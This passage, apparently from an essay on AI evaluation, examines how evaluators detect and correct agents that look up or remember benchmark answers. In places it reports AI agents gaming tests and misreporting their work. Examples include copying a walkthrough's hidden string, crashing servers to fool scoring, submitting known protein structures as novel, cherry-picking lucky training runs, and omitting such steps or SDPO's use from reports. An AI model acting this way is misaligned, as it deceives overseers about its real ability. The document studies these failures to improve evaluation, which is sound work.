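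The resulting rates are low. Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by finding a solution online in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must recover a hidden string. In one such run, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for the format of the hidden string and submitted what it found. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix old software bugs, 0.1% of runs succeeded by consulting newer versions of the code, and another 0.2% by gaming the tests. The highest rate was 4.80%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known security flaws. But all of those runs fooled the scoring system, mostly by crashing a server in a way the task didn't intend, and none of them involved looking up an answer.

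Some cases are less clear than the GPT-5 one. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had searched a project's history and read a later change to the tests for the bug it was fixing. Claude hadn't seen the fix itself, so CAISI didn't count this as reviewing the solution. Under the strike-out procedure, an evaluator would also have to check whether Claude's fix relied on the changed tests, since they can reveal how the corrected program should behave.

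CAISI rightly treats its rates as lower bounds. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues grouped similar transcripts and had an agent search the groups so that it could compare runs. They found nearly four times as many cases of cheating on Cybench as earlier audits had.

Stein and colleagues also found a leak that a check of web searches alone would miss. In the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the developers' instruction files gave the agent correct answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry that used the same model, the pass rate dropped from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry fell from first place to fourteenth. This is a rough form of strike-out for a whole benchmark, using another agent's results to estimate what the first would have done unaided.

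### False alarms

Automatic review can also report leaks that don't exist. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for businesses, and checked every task for leaks before scoring any runs. A program searched the agent's files, the records of its model calls and its event log for suspicious strings, and found 348 matches across seven tasks. People read each match in context and found no real leaks. The matches came from the phrase "ground truth", which the agents used for the answers to test cases they had made up.

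Srivastava and colleagues had deliberately set the program to flag too much, which is a sound way to begin as long as somebody reads the hits. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends starting with overzealous reviewers, for example by having them flag every internet search. It further suggests flagging successful solutions that differ from the intended one. That works for hacking challenges, where a shortcut usually looks different from the proper route. In a rediscovery task, it could flag an honest investigation and miss run A, which matches the published explanation perfectly. It still helps to give reviewers the intended solution, so that they know what to look for in the agent's sources.

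A strict search has the opposite problem. *Agent2World* (2025), whose agents write programs that simulate simple environments, checked whether any ten consecutive words or symbols in the reference programs also appeared in the pages an agent had retrieved, and found no matches. That is fairly reassuring for code, because a copied program tends to keep its wording, but the same result would mean very little for the month error. A blog post could give away the whole explanation without sharing ten consecutive words with the paper.

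### What a transcript leaves out

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends using transcripts to check whether a benchmark keeps agents away from its answers, since a transcript can show an agent reaching one. A transcript with no visible leak is weaker evidence that none occurred, because the transcript may be incomplete.

Some commercial agents don't disclose their searches. For Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues had only the final answer, a summary and the addresses of the pages it had visited. They could establish that a page contained the answer, but they couldn't see Gemini's reasoning before it read the page, which steps 3 and 4 require. They want developers to release the queries and intermediate evidence as well.

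The reasoning may be missing too. AISI examined cheating on its cybersecurity tests and found that models often wrote no reasoning about what they were doing. When asked afterwards, they did not reliably report what they had done, and some described it as allowed. An agent's statement that it found the mechanism before reading the paper is therefore poor evidence unless the transcript contains the earlier answer. Written reasoning can also be incomplete, so a dated working answer and the experiments behind it are better evidence than the agent's reasoning or its later account.

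A transcript also doesn't record what the model remembers from training. *Glasseek* reports that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of the questions in BrowseComp without searching. In run D the agent never opened the month paper, so step 2 finds no source to strike out and the procedure gives a false pass.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests asking a language model to find the "critical juncture" at which an agent departed from a reference solution. For run D, a reader would look for the reverse, a point where the agent suddenly starts following the published solution without stating a reason. The agent patches heads 4 and 9 in layer 14 before any others. That could be luck, or it could be based on an earlier result that the agent didn't mention, but it is a good reason to test what the agent already knew.

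## Running the task again with the answer blocked

To apply the agent reading to run A, an evaluator has to make that run's agent try again without the month paper. This is a blocked rerun, in which the same agent attempts the same task again without access to the removal set.

The evaluator first writes down the removal set and then has to block it in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages, because a search result can display the answer before the agent opens anything, as happened with the food shop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes a blocklist that covers both tools. Anthropic wrote the list for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, and printed it in an appendix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also has such an appendix. Publishing the list lets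 other people check what the developer removed.

The search tool should leave blocked pages out of its results without any notice. If it returns "access denied" beside the title of the month paper, the agent learns the title and that someone chose to hide the paper.

The evaluator keeps the model, instructions, tools and budget the same and runs the agent several times, because a single success or failure may be luck. Suppose run A's agent finds the mechanism in 6 of 10 blocked attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate is wide, from 31% to 83%, but the agent can do the work some of the time. The evaluator compares this rate with the agent's rate when the paper is available, and checks the blocked transcripts for copies of the paper that the blocklist missed. Blocking does not remove what the model remembers from training.

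### Blocking one website

Han and colleagues gave the first careful example in August 2025. They tested three search agents made by Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face for 80 to 86 questions, a little over 3% of the total. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA.

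On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on questions where they had found a copy, by more than 10 percentage points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. Those questions may have been easier, which is also a problem for Wang and colleagues' comparison. Han and colleagues therefore gave the agents the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, which produced the drop of about 15%. Difficulty can't explain the drop, because the questions hadn't changed.

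If the 15% means percentage points, the copies on Hugging Face raised the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point. That is small, although Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 beat the smaller o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

Han and colleagues looked for copies by checking whether a page's address contained "huggingface" and "hle", the benchmark's short name. This missed copies on blogs and would presumably have flagged unrelated Hugging Face pages with a word like "athlete" in the address. Benchmark authors often embed a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers recognise the data and keep it out of training. An evaluator could block every page that contains the string, but this would miss some copies, because Han and colleagues found that some people had removed it before uploading them.

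They also ran each whole benchmark under five search conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could search | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The open web | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| No search | Nothing | What the agent can do from its own knowledge and reasoning |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | How much one large source of copies contributes |
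| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | How far that source could take an agent with nothing else to read |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated before the benchmark's release | How much later pages contribute, whether or not they leak the answer |

Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with open search as with no search. The date cutoff lowered scores more than blocking Hugging Face did, but they stayed well above the scores with no search or with search limited to Hugging Face. So the agents got a lot of help from older pages, most of which were probably legitimate sources.

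Switching off search completely is the easiest condition to enforce but the worst match for the counterfactual availability test. Run B's agent might have failed without search, even though its method didn't depend on the month paper. The no-search condition is therefore useful mainly as a lower bound on what an agent could do if the answer had never been published.

Han and colleagues chose Perplexity's agents because the company lets users block sites, allow only certain sites and filter by date. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered fewer controls at the time, so the researchers couldn't run the same experiments on them. An outside evaluator can do a proper blocked rerun only if the developer lets them control what the agent's search returns.

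### Why date filters leak

An evaluator can easily set a date cutoff for a rediscovery task to the day before the paper appeared, but date filters let later information through, as the forecasting questions showed. Perplexity told Han and colleagues that its filter relies on metadata and may miss pages that have none, so their date condition may have let some later pages through.

The problem is worse for older answers. El Lahib and colleagues found that 46% of the pages returned by Google's date filter contained information from after the cutoff when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, presumably because older pages have had longer to pick up additions. Much of that information was irrelevant to the question, but an evaluator who builds tasks from well-known findings several years old should still expect the filter to perform badly.

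Even if a filter removed every later page, the search engine would still rank the remaining pages using what people have read and linked to since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6", limited to articles from before 2020, that returned results about the United States near the top, presumably because of the attack on the Capitol on that date in 2021. In the month example, an old and obscure paper on how models represent calendars might come first because the month paper cited it and made it popular. The agent would then start in the right place without having read anything published too late.

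El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead, though they didn't test one. A frozen copy keeps out later edits and sidebars, but it doesn't automatically fix the ranking. One forecasting system they describe lets Google rank the results and then shows only pages stored before the event, so today's ranking still decides the order. An evaluator also needs an archive from before the answer appeared, and can't create one afterward.

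### Withholding most of a paper

An evaluator who cuts off the internet and supplies all the reading material can control what the agent sees. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, and asked them to rebuild three published AI tools for biology. The agent got only the abstract of the paper describing the tool in one condition, and the full paper in the other. Each agent made three attempts in each condition, and the researchers scored the resulting tool's performance as a percentage of the original's.

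The abstract-only condition removes less than the test would, because the agent can still learn from the abstract what kind of tool works. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the paper's other details help. For ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, four agents averaged 84.5% with the abstract and 92.2% with the paper, and every agent's average rose. For a tool that designs drug-like molecules, the paper made almost no difference, because the agents already matched the original without it.

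The third tool, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein structures, and the results for it show why one attempt isn't enough. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.9%, 1.1% and 0.0% in three runs with the abstract, and 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% in three runs with the paper. An evaluator who ran each condition once could have concluded that the paper raised the score by 60 points or lowered it by 57. Muthupandiyan and colleagues rightly conclude that we can't tell from these runs whether the paper helped.

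The original developers' training code, run for the same 12 hours, reached 89% of the published performance on ProteinMPNN and 0% on RFdiffusion3. The code wasn't adapted to the smaller budget, so a better result might be possible. But when the published method fails within the budget, an agent's failure without that method is poor evidence that it needed the missing information, because it may just have needed more time. Rediscovery tasks would benefit from a similar check, in which the evaluator gives an agent the published method and sees whether it can get the published result within the budget.

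GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% on RFdiffusion3 in both conditions without building the tool. It submitted a table of known protein structures instead, and between 86% and 98% of its supposedly new designs were near-identical to existing ones. Blocking the paper and the web had left another shortcut open, so the matching scores didn't show that the model could do the task without the paper. The evaluator should therefore read the blocked runs as carefully as the original ones.

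### Planting a shortcut instead of removing one

The same logic applies when a shortcut is added rather than blocked. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) added a shortcut to the data that agents could see and left it out of a second set that they couldn't. An agent whose program depended on the shortcut would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

In one of their three tasks, the agent predicts a number from 50 measurements, and many rows of data come from the same source. Imagine readings from several devices, each of which always reads a fixed amount too high or too low. The number to predict is

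y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x holds the 50 measurements, β holds the weights the agent should learn, and b is the device's fixed error. The visible test data contain the same devices as the training data, so a program can memorise each device's error and score very well. The hidden data come from new devices, and only the part with β still works.

Across seven agents, the two language models acting as judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning the agent had raised its score in a way that didn't achieve the real goal. On the two tasks that ask for a number, the median error in those runs was 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the visible data, compared with 0.012 higher in the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Most of the honest runs also did slightly worse on the hidden data, so a small gap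 is weak evidence of reward hacking.

"Reward hacking" is arguably a harsh name for learning a device's error, since learning it would be sensible if the same devices turned up again. Prasad and colleagues added a rule against such shortcuts in half of the runs, and the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the rule. Whatever we call the behaviour, the gap between the two scores measures how much the program depended on the shortcut.

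This design is closer to the method reading than a blocked rerun is, because the agent doesn't try the task again. The researchers run the program it already submitted in a setting where the shortcut is missing. This removes the luck of a second attempt, but it only works for solutions that can run on new data, which excludes a written explanation of the month error.

If the task asks for an explanation, an evaluator could plant a false answer instead. Suppose the agent's search returns an invented paper that names heads 5 and 11 as the cause. An agent that reports those heads has copied the answer, while one that patches them, sees no effect and keeps looking has done some research. A careful agent might still waste half its budget on the false lead, so the evaluator should compare both its explanations and its success rate with those from ordinary runs.

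### Eleven flagged solutions

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp. In the configuration where a coordinating agent gives work to several others, an improved detection system flagged 11 solutions as unintended. Anthropic extended its blocklist and ran those 11 questions again with the leaks removed. Opus got 8 of them right, and its score for that configuration fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

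The eight repeated successes are good evidence that Opus can answer those questions without the leaks, provided the new blocklist caught every copy. They don't give a precise success rate, because the 95% interval for 8 out of 11 is about 43% to 90%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, contains the same kind of correction. The system again flagged 11 solutions, and this time only 5 stayed correct. The interval is 21% to 72%, which overlaps heavily with the one for Opus. If both models had the same underlying success rate, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 39% of the time. (Sonnet's score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, which is seven questions and not six, so one of the published figures may be slightly off.)

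The three questions Opus got wrong with the answer blocked don't prove that it had needed the leak to solve them. All 11 solutions had been marked correct the first time, and some may have been lucky, so some could fail on a rerun even if Opus hadn't relied on the leak. If Opus solves questions like these 80% of the time without any leak, it would get about 9 of the 11 right again on average, and at least three wrong in 38% of reruns.

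This selection also lowers the corrected score. At an 80% success rate, Anthropic should expect to lose 2.2 of the 11 questions just by asking them again, which would account for 0.17 of the 0.24 percentage points in the correction. Opus didn't get a second try at the questions it originally got wrong, so gains on those couldn't offset the loss.

Whether we can conclude that the leaks helped Sonnet depends on how often it solves these questions without a leak, which nobody has measured. If it solves them 80% of the time, six or more failures would occur in only about 1% of reruns, and the leaks almost certainly helped. If it solves them 60% of the time, that many failures would occur in 25% of reruns. The lower rate is plausible, because agents may look for shortcuts mainly on questions they find hard.

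### A control group with nothing blocked

The remedy is to also rerun the same questions with nothing blocked. Chance affects these control reruns as much as the blocked ones, so the difference between the two success rates is due to the block. If Opus gets 8 of the 11 right with the leaks blocked and 9 right with everything available, the leaks probably mattered little. If it repeatedly gets all 11 right with everything available but keeps missing the same three with the leaks blocked, it probably needed the leak for those three.

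The comparison excludes the original runs because the evaluator chose them for their success. An agent in the control group may fail to find the leak the second time. The comparison is still valid because it measures the effect of having the answer available, which the probability of necessity also concerns.

Eleven attempts with the block and 11 without are too few. An evaluator needs about 80 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60%. The evaluator could reach that number by trying each of the 11 questions seven or eight times each way, but the result would then apply to those 11 questions and not to leaked questions in general.

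A second control would use the new blocklist to rerun tasks whose successful solutions the detection system did not flag. These solutions had no known leak, so if the reruns also fail more often than they do with nothing blocked, the list is probably removing useful pages unrelated to the answers.

Han and colleagues had less need for a control. They flagged a question whenever the agent retrieved a copy, whether or not it then answered correctly, so they weren't selecting lucky successes.

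Blocking the answer can also make agents score lower than they would with no tools. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a further experiment by the *LiveBrowseComp* researchers. They left the agents' search tool working but removed every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5's score on BrowseComp questions fell from 44.5% with no tools to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The agents had apparently dropped correct guesses when they couldn't find anything to confirm them.

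That experiment removed much more than leaked answer keys, and BrowseComp requires an agent to find published facts, but a milder version of the same thing could happen on a research task. An agent might suspect the right heads, find no paper that mentions them and drop the idea. It would then have failed more from a lack of confidence than from an inability to investigate. A few attempts with search switched off would help to detect this, because an agent that does better with no search than with blocked search is being misled by the empty results.

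### Scoring the runs that a detector flags

Evaluators also have to decide how to count a flagged run in the final score. They can mark it wrong, replace it with a blocked rerun, exclude it, or publish figures with and without it. Anthropic used two of these policies in the same correction. It reran the 11 multi-agent solutions but marked three flagged single-agent solutions wrong, which lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model flags transcripts, people review them, and Anthropic marks the confirmed cases wrong.

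The choice of how to score flagged solutions matters little when there are 11 cases among 1,266. Anthropic reran the 11 multi-agent cases, which gave a score of 86.57%. Marking them all wrong would have given 85.94%, and excluding them would have given 86.69%. But using different policies for the multi-agent and single-agent configurations does affect the comparison between them. The multi-agent configuration leads by 2.84 points in the published scores, and would have led by 2.21 points if Anthropic had marked every flagged solution wrong in both.

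With more flagged runs, the policies can give very different pictures of an agent. Take two invented agents that can each solve 60 of 100 tasks without help. The first looks up the answers to 20 tasks that it can't solve. The second looks up 20 that it could have solved. Suppose that the detector finds every lookup and that the reruns involve no luck:

| Policy | Looks up 20 tasks it can't solve | Looks up 20 tasks it could solve |
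|---|---|---|
| Leave as correct | 80% | 60% |
| Mark wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Blocked rerun | 60% | 60% |
| Exclude | 75% | 50% |

Only the blocked rerun gives both agents the correct score of 60%. Marking flagged runs wrong gives the first agent the correct score but makes the second agent's too low. Excluding flagged runs makes both scores wrong, and it inflates the score of the agent that looks things up when stuck, because it removes the tasks that agent would have failed. It also leaves each agent with a different set of tasks, which makes their scores hard to compare.

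Reruns cost money and need the controls described above. An evaluator who can't afford them should at least publish the pass rate both with and without the passes flagged as cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports both for 22 models on a set of hacking tasks. On average, 41.5% of attempts passed, but only 26.1% passed without cheating. The second figure counts flagged passes as failures, though some of the models could presumably have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the flagged passes out of the total would have given about 31%, and readers who saw only that figure couldn't have told how often the models had cheated.

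If a developer uses the score to train the agent, the choice of policy also affects what the agent learns, because training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Leaving flagged runs as correct teaches it to look answers up. Marking them wrong is better, but the agent still has an incentive to look answers up if the detector misses some lookups. Suppose the detector catches 90% of lookups, the agent has a 5% chance of solving a hard task honestly, and only a correct answer earns a point. Looking the answer up then earns 0.10 points on average, and honest work earns 0.05. The agent would also learn to prefer the kinds of lookup that the detector misses. To make honest work score better on average, the developer would have to score a detected lookup below an honest failure, but false alarms would then do more harm because they would punish the agent for legitimate reading.

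A rerun gives the fairest measurement but does little to deter lookups. If the developer credits the rerun's score to the original attempt, a detected lookup receives the same reward on average as honest work would have, and an undetected one receives more. In the same example, looking the answer up gets 0.145 points. The developer can avoid this by training only on the steps the agent took in the rerun. Exclusion has a similar weakness, because training then discourages honest failures but not excluded lookups. Publishing both figures affects training only once the developer chooses one as the reward, and choosing the higher one rewards lookups again. Blocking the removal set from the first training attempt avoids most of these problems, although unlisted copies will still get through.

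## When the model already remembers the answer

Blocking web pages wouldn't help with run D. Its agent never opened the month paper, so a rerun with those pages blocked would use the same model with the same memory, and very likely get the same result. Training slightly adjusts billions of parameters for each passage the model reads, and each parameter is also used for many other things, so nobody can simply find the ones that hold "heads 4 and 9 in layer 14" and erase them.

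One reply is that remembering an answer isn't enough to pass a research task. *FIRE-Bench* gives the agent a question, datasets and evaluation criteria, and Wang and colleagues point out that even an agent that has seen the original paper must write working code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. Du and Chung (2026) say much the same about the rediscovery tasks in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, where a finding counts only if the agents' report supports it with experiments.

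But run D did all of that. An agent that must provide evidence can't merely recite the answer, but it can still use the answer to choose experiments.

Du and Chung's system, Station, shows how hard it is to tell from results alone whether a model remembered the answer. Six agents, running on models from three companies, propose research, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read. Du and Chung gave them the questions of three recent conference papers and the materials needed to study them, but withheld the findings and switched off the web. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Other agent systems, with at least as much time for experiments, recovered 14.4% to 20.6%.

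The models' training cutoffs, the dates after which their training data contain little or nothing, range from January 2025 to January 2026. The oldest of the three papers appeared in April 2025, and Du and Chung accept that some of the models may have been trained on it. They argue that the other systems used the same models and recovered much less. This is a good reason to think that memory alone didn't produce Station's score, but Station could also be better at getting models to use what they remember. It regularly gives each agent a prompt to reflect on, and two of the prompts in its pool include the instruction "Recall a human researcher solving a problem similar to the research task", which could lead a model trained on the withheld paper to recall the work in it.

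The findings that the agents missed are better evidence for Du and Chung. The oldest paper studies a program that plays a box-pushing game, and one of its more distinctive findings is that the program plans both forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. Station recovered 75.8% of that paper's findings but not this one, which agents working from memory would probably have looked for. At least one of the models has a January 2025 cutoff, and running all of Station on that model, including the coding assistant, would be a cleaner check because it would rule out most of the possible leakage through training.

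### Asking the model what it remembers

The easiest check is to ask the model for the answer, as Haklay and colleagues did when they got Claude to list the components of a published circuit. The evaluator should ask a fresh copy of the model, because the agent that did the research has learned the answer by the end of the run.

The simplest question an evaluator can ask is whether the model recognises the paper from its title, or from a version with the findings removed. A yes is weak evidence, because a model may also say yes to a paper written after its training ended. Its training data included many similar papers, and there is no penalty for a confident yes. A no is also weak evidence, since a model can reproduce a fact without being able to identify the source.

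The evaluator can ask for the authors' names and check the answer, but a model can get some names right without knowing anything about the month paper. If the paper has an author called Li or Wang, a model that guesses common surnames will get one right. If the authors had already published a well-known paper on arithmetic errors, a model could name most of them by assuming that the same group wrote the sequel. And a model that can't name a single author may still remember which heads matter.

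It is better to ask for the finding itself and for details that the model couldn't easily guess. "The model adds the month's number" is a fairly natural guess for anyone who hears that sentences with months produce wrong sums. The heads are harder to guess, because if the model in the example has 24 layers with 12 heads each, its 288 heads form 41,328 possible pairs. A model that names heads 4 and 9 in layer 14 on its first attempt has almost certainly seen them somewhere.

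For the parts that a model could guess, the evaluator needs to know how often guessing works. An older model whose training ended before the paper appeared can supply that baseline, since any correct answers it gives must be guesses. Suppose that the older model describes the mechanism correctly in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 7. Some of the difference may come from the newer model being a better guesser. The evaluator can check this by asking both models about similar papers that are too recent for either of them to have read. If the older model gets 3 in 10 right there as well, and the newer one 5, then better guessing accounts for two of the four extra successes, which leaves two for memory. (Real comparisons would need far more than ten attempts.)

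A few failed attempts don't prove that the model can't recall the answer. If it recalls the heads one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing them at least once, and it takes 29 attempts to reach 95%. The materials in the actual task may also trigger recall when a bare question doesn't, so the evaluator should include the task's code and data in the prompt. Du and Chung report that prompting their models directly failed to recover most of the withheld findings. This makes complete recall less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a partial memory that gives the agents a good place to start.

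Even a clear positive result on the memory questions shows only that the agent remembers the answer, and it may not have used it. An agent that remembers heads 4 and 9 but tests all 288 heads in order should still pass under the method reading, so the evaluator has to read the transcript as well as the answers to the memory questions.

### Choosing a model that never read the paper

A model can't remember an answer that was published after its training ended. Differences in training cutoffs therefore create a kind of natural experiment, in which only some models could have learned the answer during training.

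The research group Epoch AI built its InnovationEval test on this idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from a task about post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Agents had to invent a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. For comparison, the researchers used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique published in January 2026 that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

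Neither came close. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the two techniques after similar amounts of training time, the figure was 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from older techniques that Sol knew about. Using them passes the counterfactual availability test, because they would exist without the SDPO paper, but the task was to find something new.

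Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Fable 5 reported an improvement because it had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Sol had also done this and left it out of its report. An evaluator who trusted the two write-ups might have concluded that the models could do well without the published answer.

Before Owen and Bye had finished their write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its report didn't mention SDPO, but during the run it had searched the starting code for that name. This is run D, except that the agent left visible evidence. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments, and neither model fully solved the task.

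Astra's lead over Sol could come from remembering the paper, from being a newer and generally stronger model, or from both. Astra might have beaten Sol even on a problem that neither had seen. Any comparison between an older model and a newer one has this ambiguity, because the model with the later cutoff is usually better trained in every other respect. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need a copy of Astra trained without any text about SDPO.

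The evaluator can also give the answer to the older model. This holds ability fixed, since the same model attempts the task with and without the answer. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still couldn't match the published result, so its original failure can't have been due only to not knowing about SDPO.

Choosing an older model works only for recent answers. If the month paper is three years old, the evaluator needs a model from more than three years ago, which would probably be too weak to carry out the investigation. The period when a suitable model is available can also be short, as it was for SDPO. A model's cutoff is only an approximate guide, because developers sometimes add later material in post-training and an idea may circulate in talks or code before its paper appears.

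### Comparing papers from before and after the cutoff

Another option is to test the same model on different papers. If memory helps a model, it should do better on papers published before its cutoff than on later ones. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang et al.) makes this comparison for o4-mini and GPT-5, listing their cutoffs as June 2024 and the end of September 2024, respectively. Both models ran in the same agent software.

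The papers may differ in difficulty, so Wang and colleagues rated each task from 1 to 3 on three scales: how many stages the investigation has, how carefully it must control for other explanations, and how complicated the analysis is. Tasks with a total of 3 or 4 count as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. The scores below are out of 100 and combine the share of the agent's claims that were right with the share of the published claims it found. The number of tasks is in brackets.

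| Model | Difficulty | Published before cutoff | Published after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

After adjusting for task difficulty, memory appears to add 6.6 points to GPT-5's average score on papers from before its cutoff, and almost exactly zero to o4-mini's. We get these figures by averaging the three differences in the table, weighting each by the number of tasks at that difficulty. GPT-5's unadjusted averages are further apart, at about 44 before the cutoff and 30 after, but six of its seven easy tasks come from before the cutoff.

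Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination, but that their numbers are too small to prove its absence. Both points are fair. A rough 95% interval around GPT-5's 6.6 points runs from −7 to 20, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

Comparing the two models could also help show whether memory helped GPT-5. Nine of the 30 papers appeared between their training cutoffs, so those papers may be in GPT-5's training data but can't be in o4-mini's. Another twelve appeared after both cutoffs. If GPT-5's lead over o4-mini were much larger on the nine than on the twelve, memory would be a likely reason, because greater ability should help on both sets. But with so few papers, only a very large difference would stand out from chance.

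Individual tasks give some hints. The best score on *Lost in the Middle* was 91.7. That paper is well known, so the agent may have remembered it, but Wang and colleagues attribute the score to the fairly straightforward experiment the task requires. Agents did much worse on a 2024 study of racial bias in medical predictions. The study removed every sign of race from each patient's notes, then added back a single racial label and compared the predictions. None of the agents removed the signs of race, and two of them scored zero. An agent that remembered the study's design would be unlikely to leave out its most important part.

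### Deleting the answer from the model

The most faithful way to remove a memory would be to retrain the model from scratch without the removal set, but that would mean repeating all of training each time. Machine unlearning is a substitute that takes less compute. It changes a finished model's parameters so that the model loses particular knowledge, usually to protect privacy, respect copyright or remove dangerous information.

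Yang proposed using it to test scientific discovery, in what he calls unlearning-as-ablation. (To ablate part of a system is to remove it and see what stops working.) The proposal has four steps:

1. Choose a result and list its forget-closure, which is everything the model has to forget. This includes direct statements and paraphrases of the result, as well as the lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to it.
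2. Unlearn the whole closure. One method is to run training in reverse on the listed material, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it.
3. Audit the model for leaks. Ask about the result in other words and through indirect questions, and look for traces of it in the model's internal activity. Then give the model a little extra training to see whether the knowledge returns.
4. Ask the model to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools, and have a program check its work.

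Yang suggests starting with a moderately difficult theorem whose proof a computer can check, or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find one string inside another. He proposed the idea in a position paper and ran no experiments.

The forget-closure is the hardest part to justify. Removing the lemmas makes sense if somebody proved them only to reach the theorem, because they might not have existed otherwise. But many lemmas are older and have other uses, so a mathematician in the imagined world would have them. The definition also has no natural stopping point. The axioms lead to the theorem too, and Yang keeps them only because he has declared them permitted. The evaluator has to draw a line somewhere between the axioms and the theorem, and the closer that line is to the axioms, the more mathematics the model has to reinvent.

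A wide closure could include activation patching in the month example, which would make run B's agent fail. The removal set is a better list of what the model should forget for the counterfactual availability test.

Yang treats a failure to derive the result as a sign that the model had depended on stored fragments, but the unlearning could also have damaged the model. He would check for damage with general-knowledge questions, but a model could answer those well and still have lost some of the algebra the theorem requires. To check for that loss, the evaluator could ask the altered model to prove other theorems of similar difficulty in the same area, and could put the forgotten theorem's proof in the prompt to see whether the model can still follow it. If it can't do either, its failure to find the proof is only weak evidence that it had depended on stored fragments.

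Apparent success can also mislead, because a model that has learned not to state a fact may still contain it. This matters a great deal for run D, whose agent never stated what it remembered about the month paper and revealed it only by choosing which heads to patch. Unlearning that only stopped the model from naming heads 4 and 9 could leave that choice unchanged. The model would then pass the simple audits while still relying on the paper.

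Yang's indirect questions are meant to catch this, but a model that answers a question requiring the theorem may either have kept some memory of it or have just worked it out. Research on unlearning counts both as leaks, whereas this test is meant to tell them apart. A strict audit would therefore reject some of the models most capable of rediscovering the result. Requiring immediate answers in the audit and allowing time to reason only in the final step would reduce this problem but not remove it.

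Unlearning also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside evaluators can do it only with models that anyone can download. For Astra or Fable, the developer would have to do the unlearning itself or give an outside evaluator access to the parameters.

### Results made of many published ideas

Deletion is even harder to define when the answer is a collection of small improvements. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 attempts by agents, running on 18 models, at a version of the contest scored by training steps. The agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap.

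Agents in the company's earlier experiments had struggled to produce new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on other people's submissions, so the company cut off internet access. But the agents could still remember what they had read in training. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes the speedrun as a public ledger of human effort. One of its examples is Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters, which cut training time by 21% in October 2024. Muon was already part of the agents' starting code, but people have kept publishing improvements since then.

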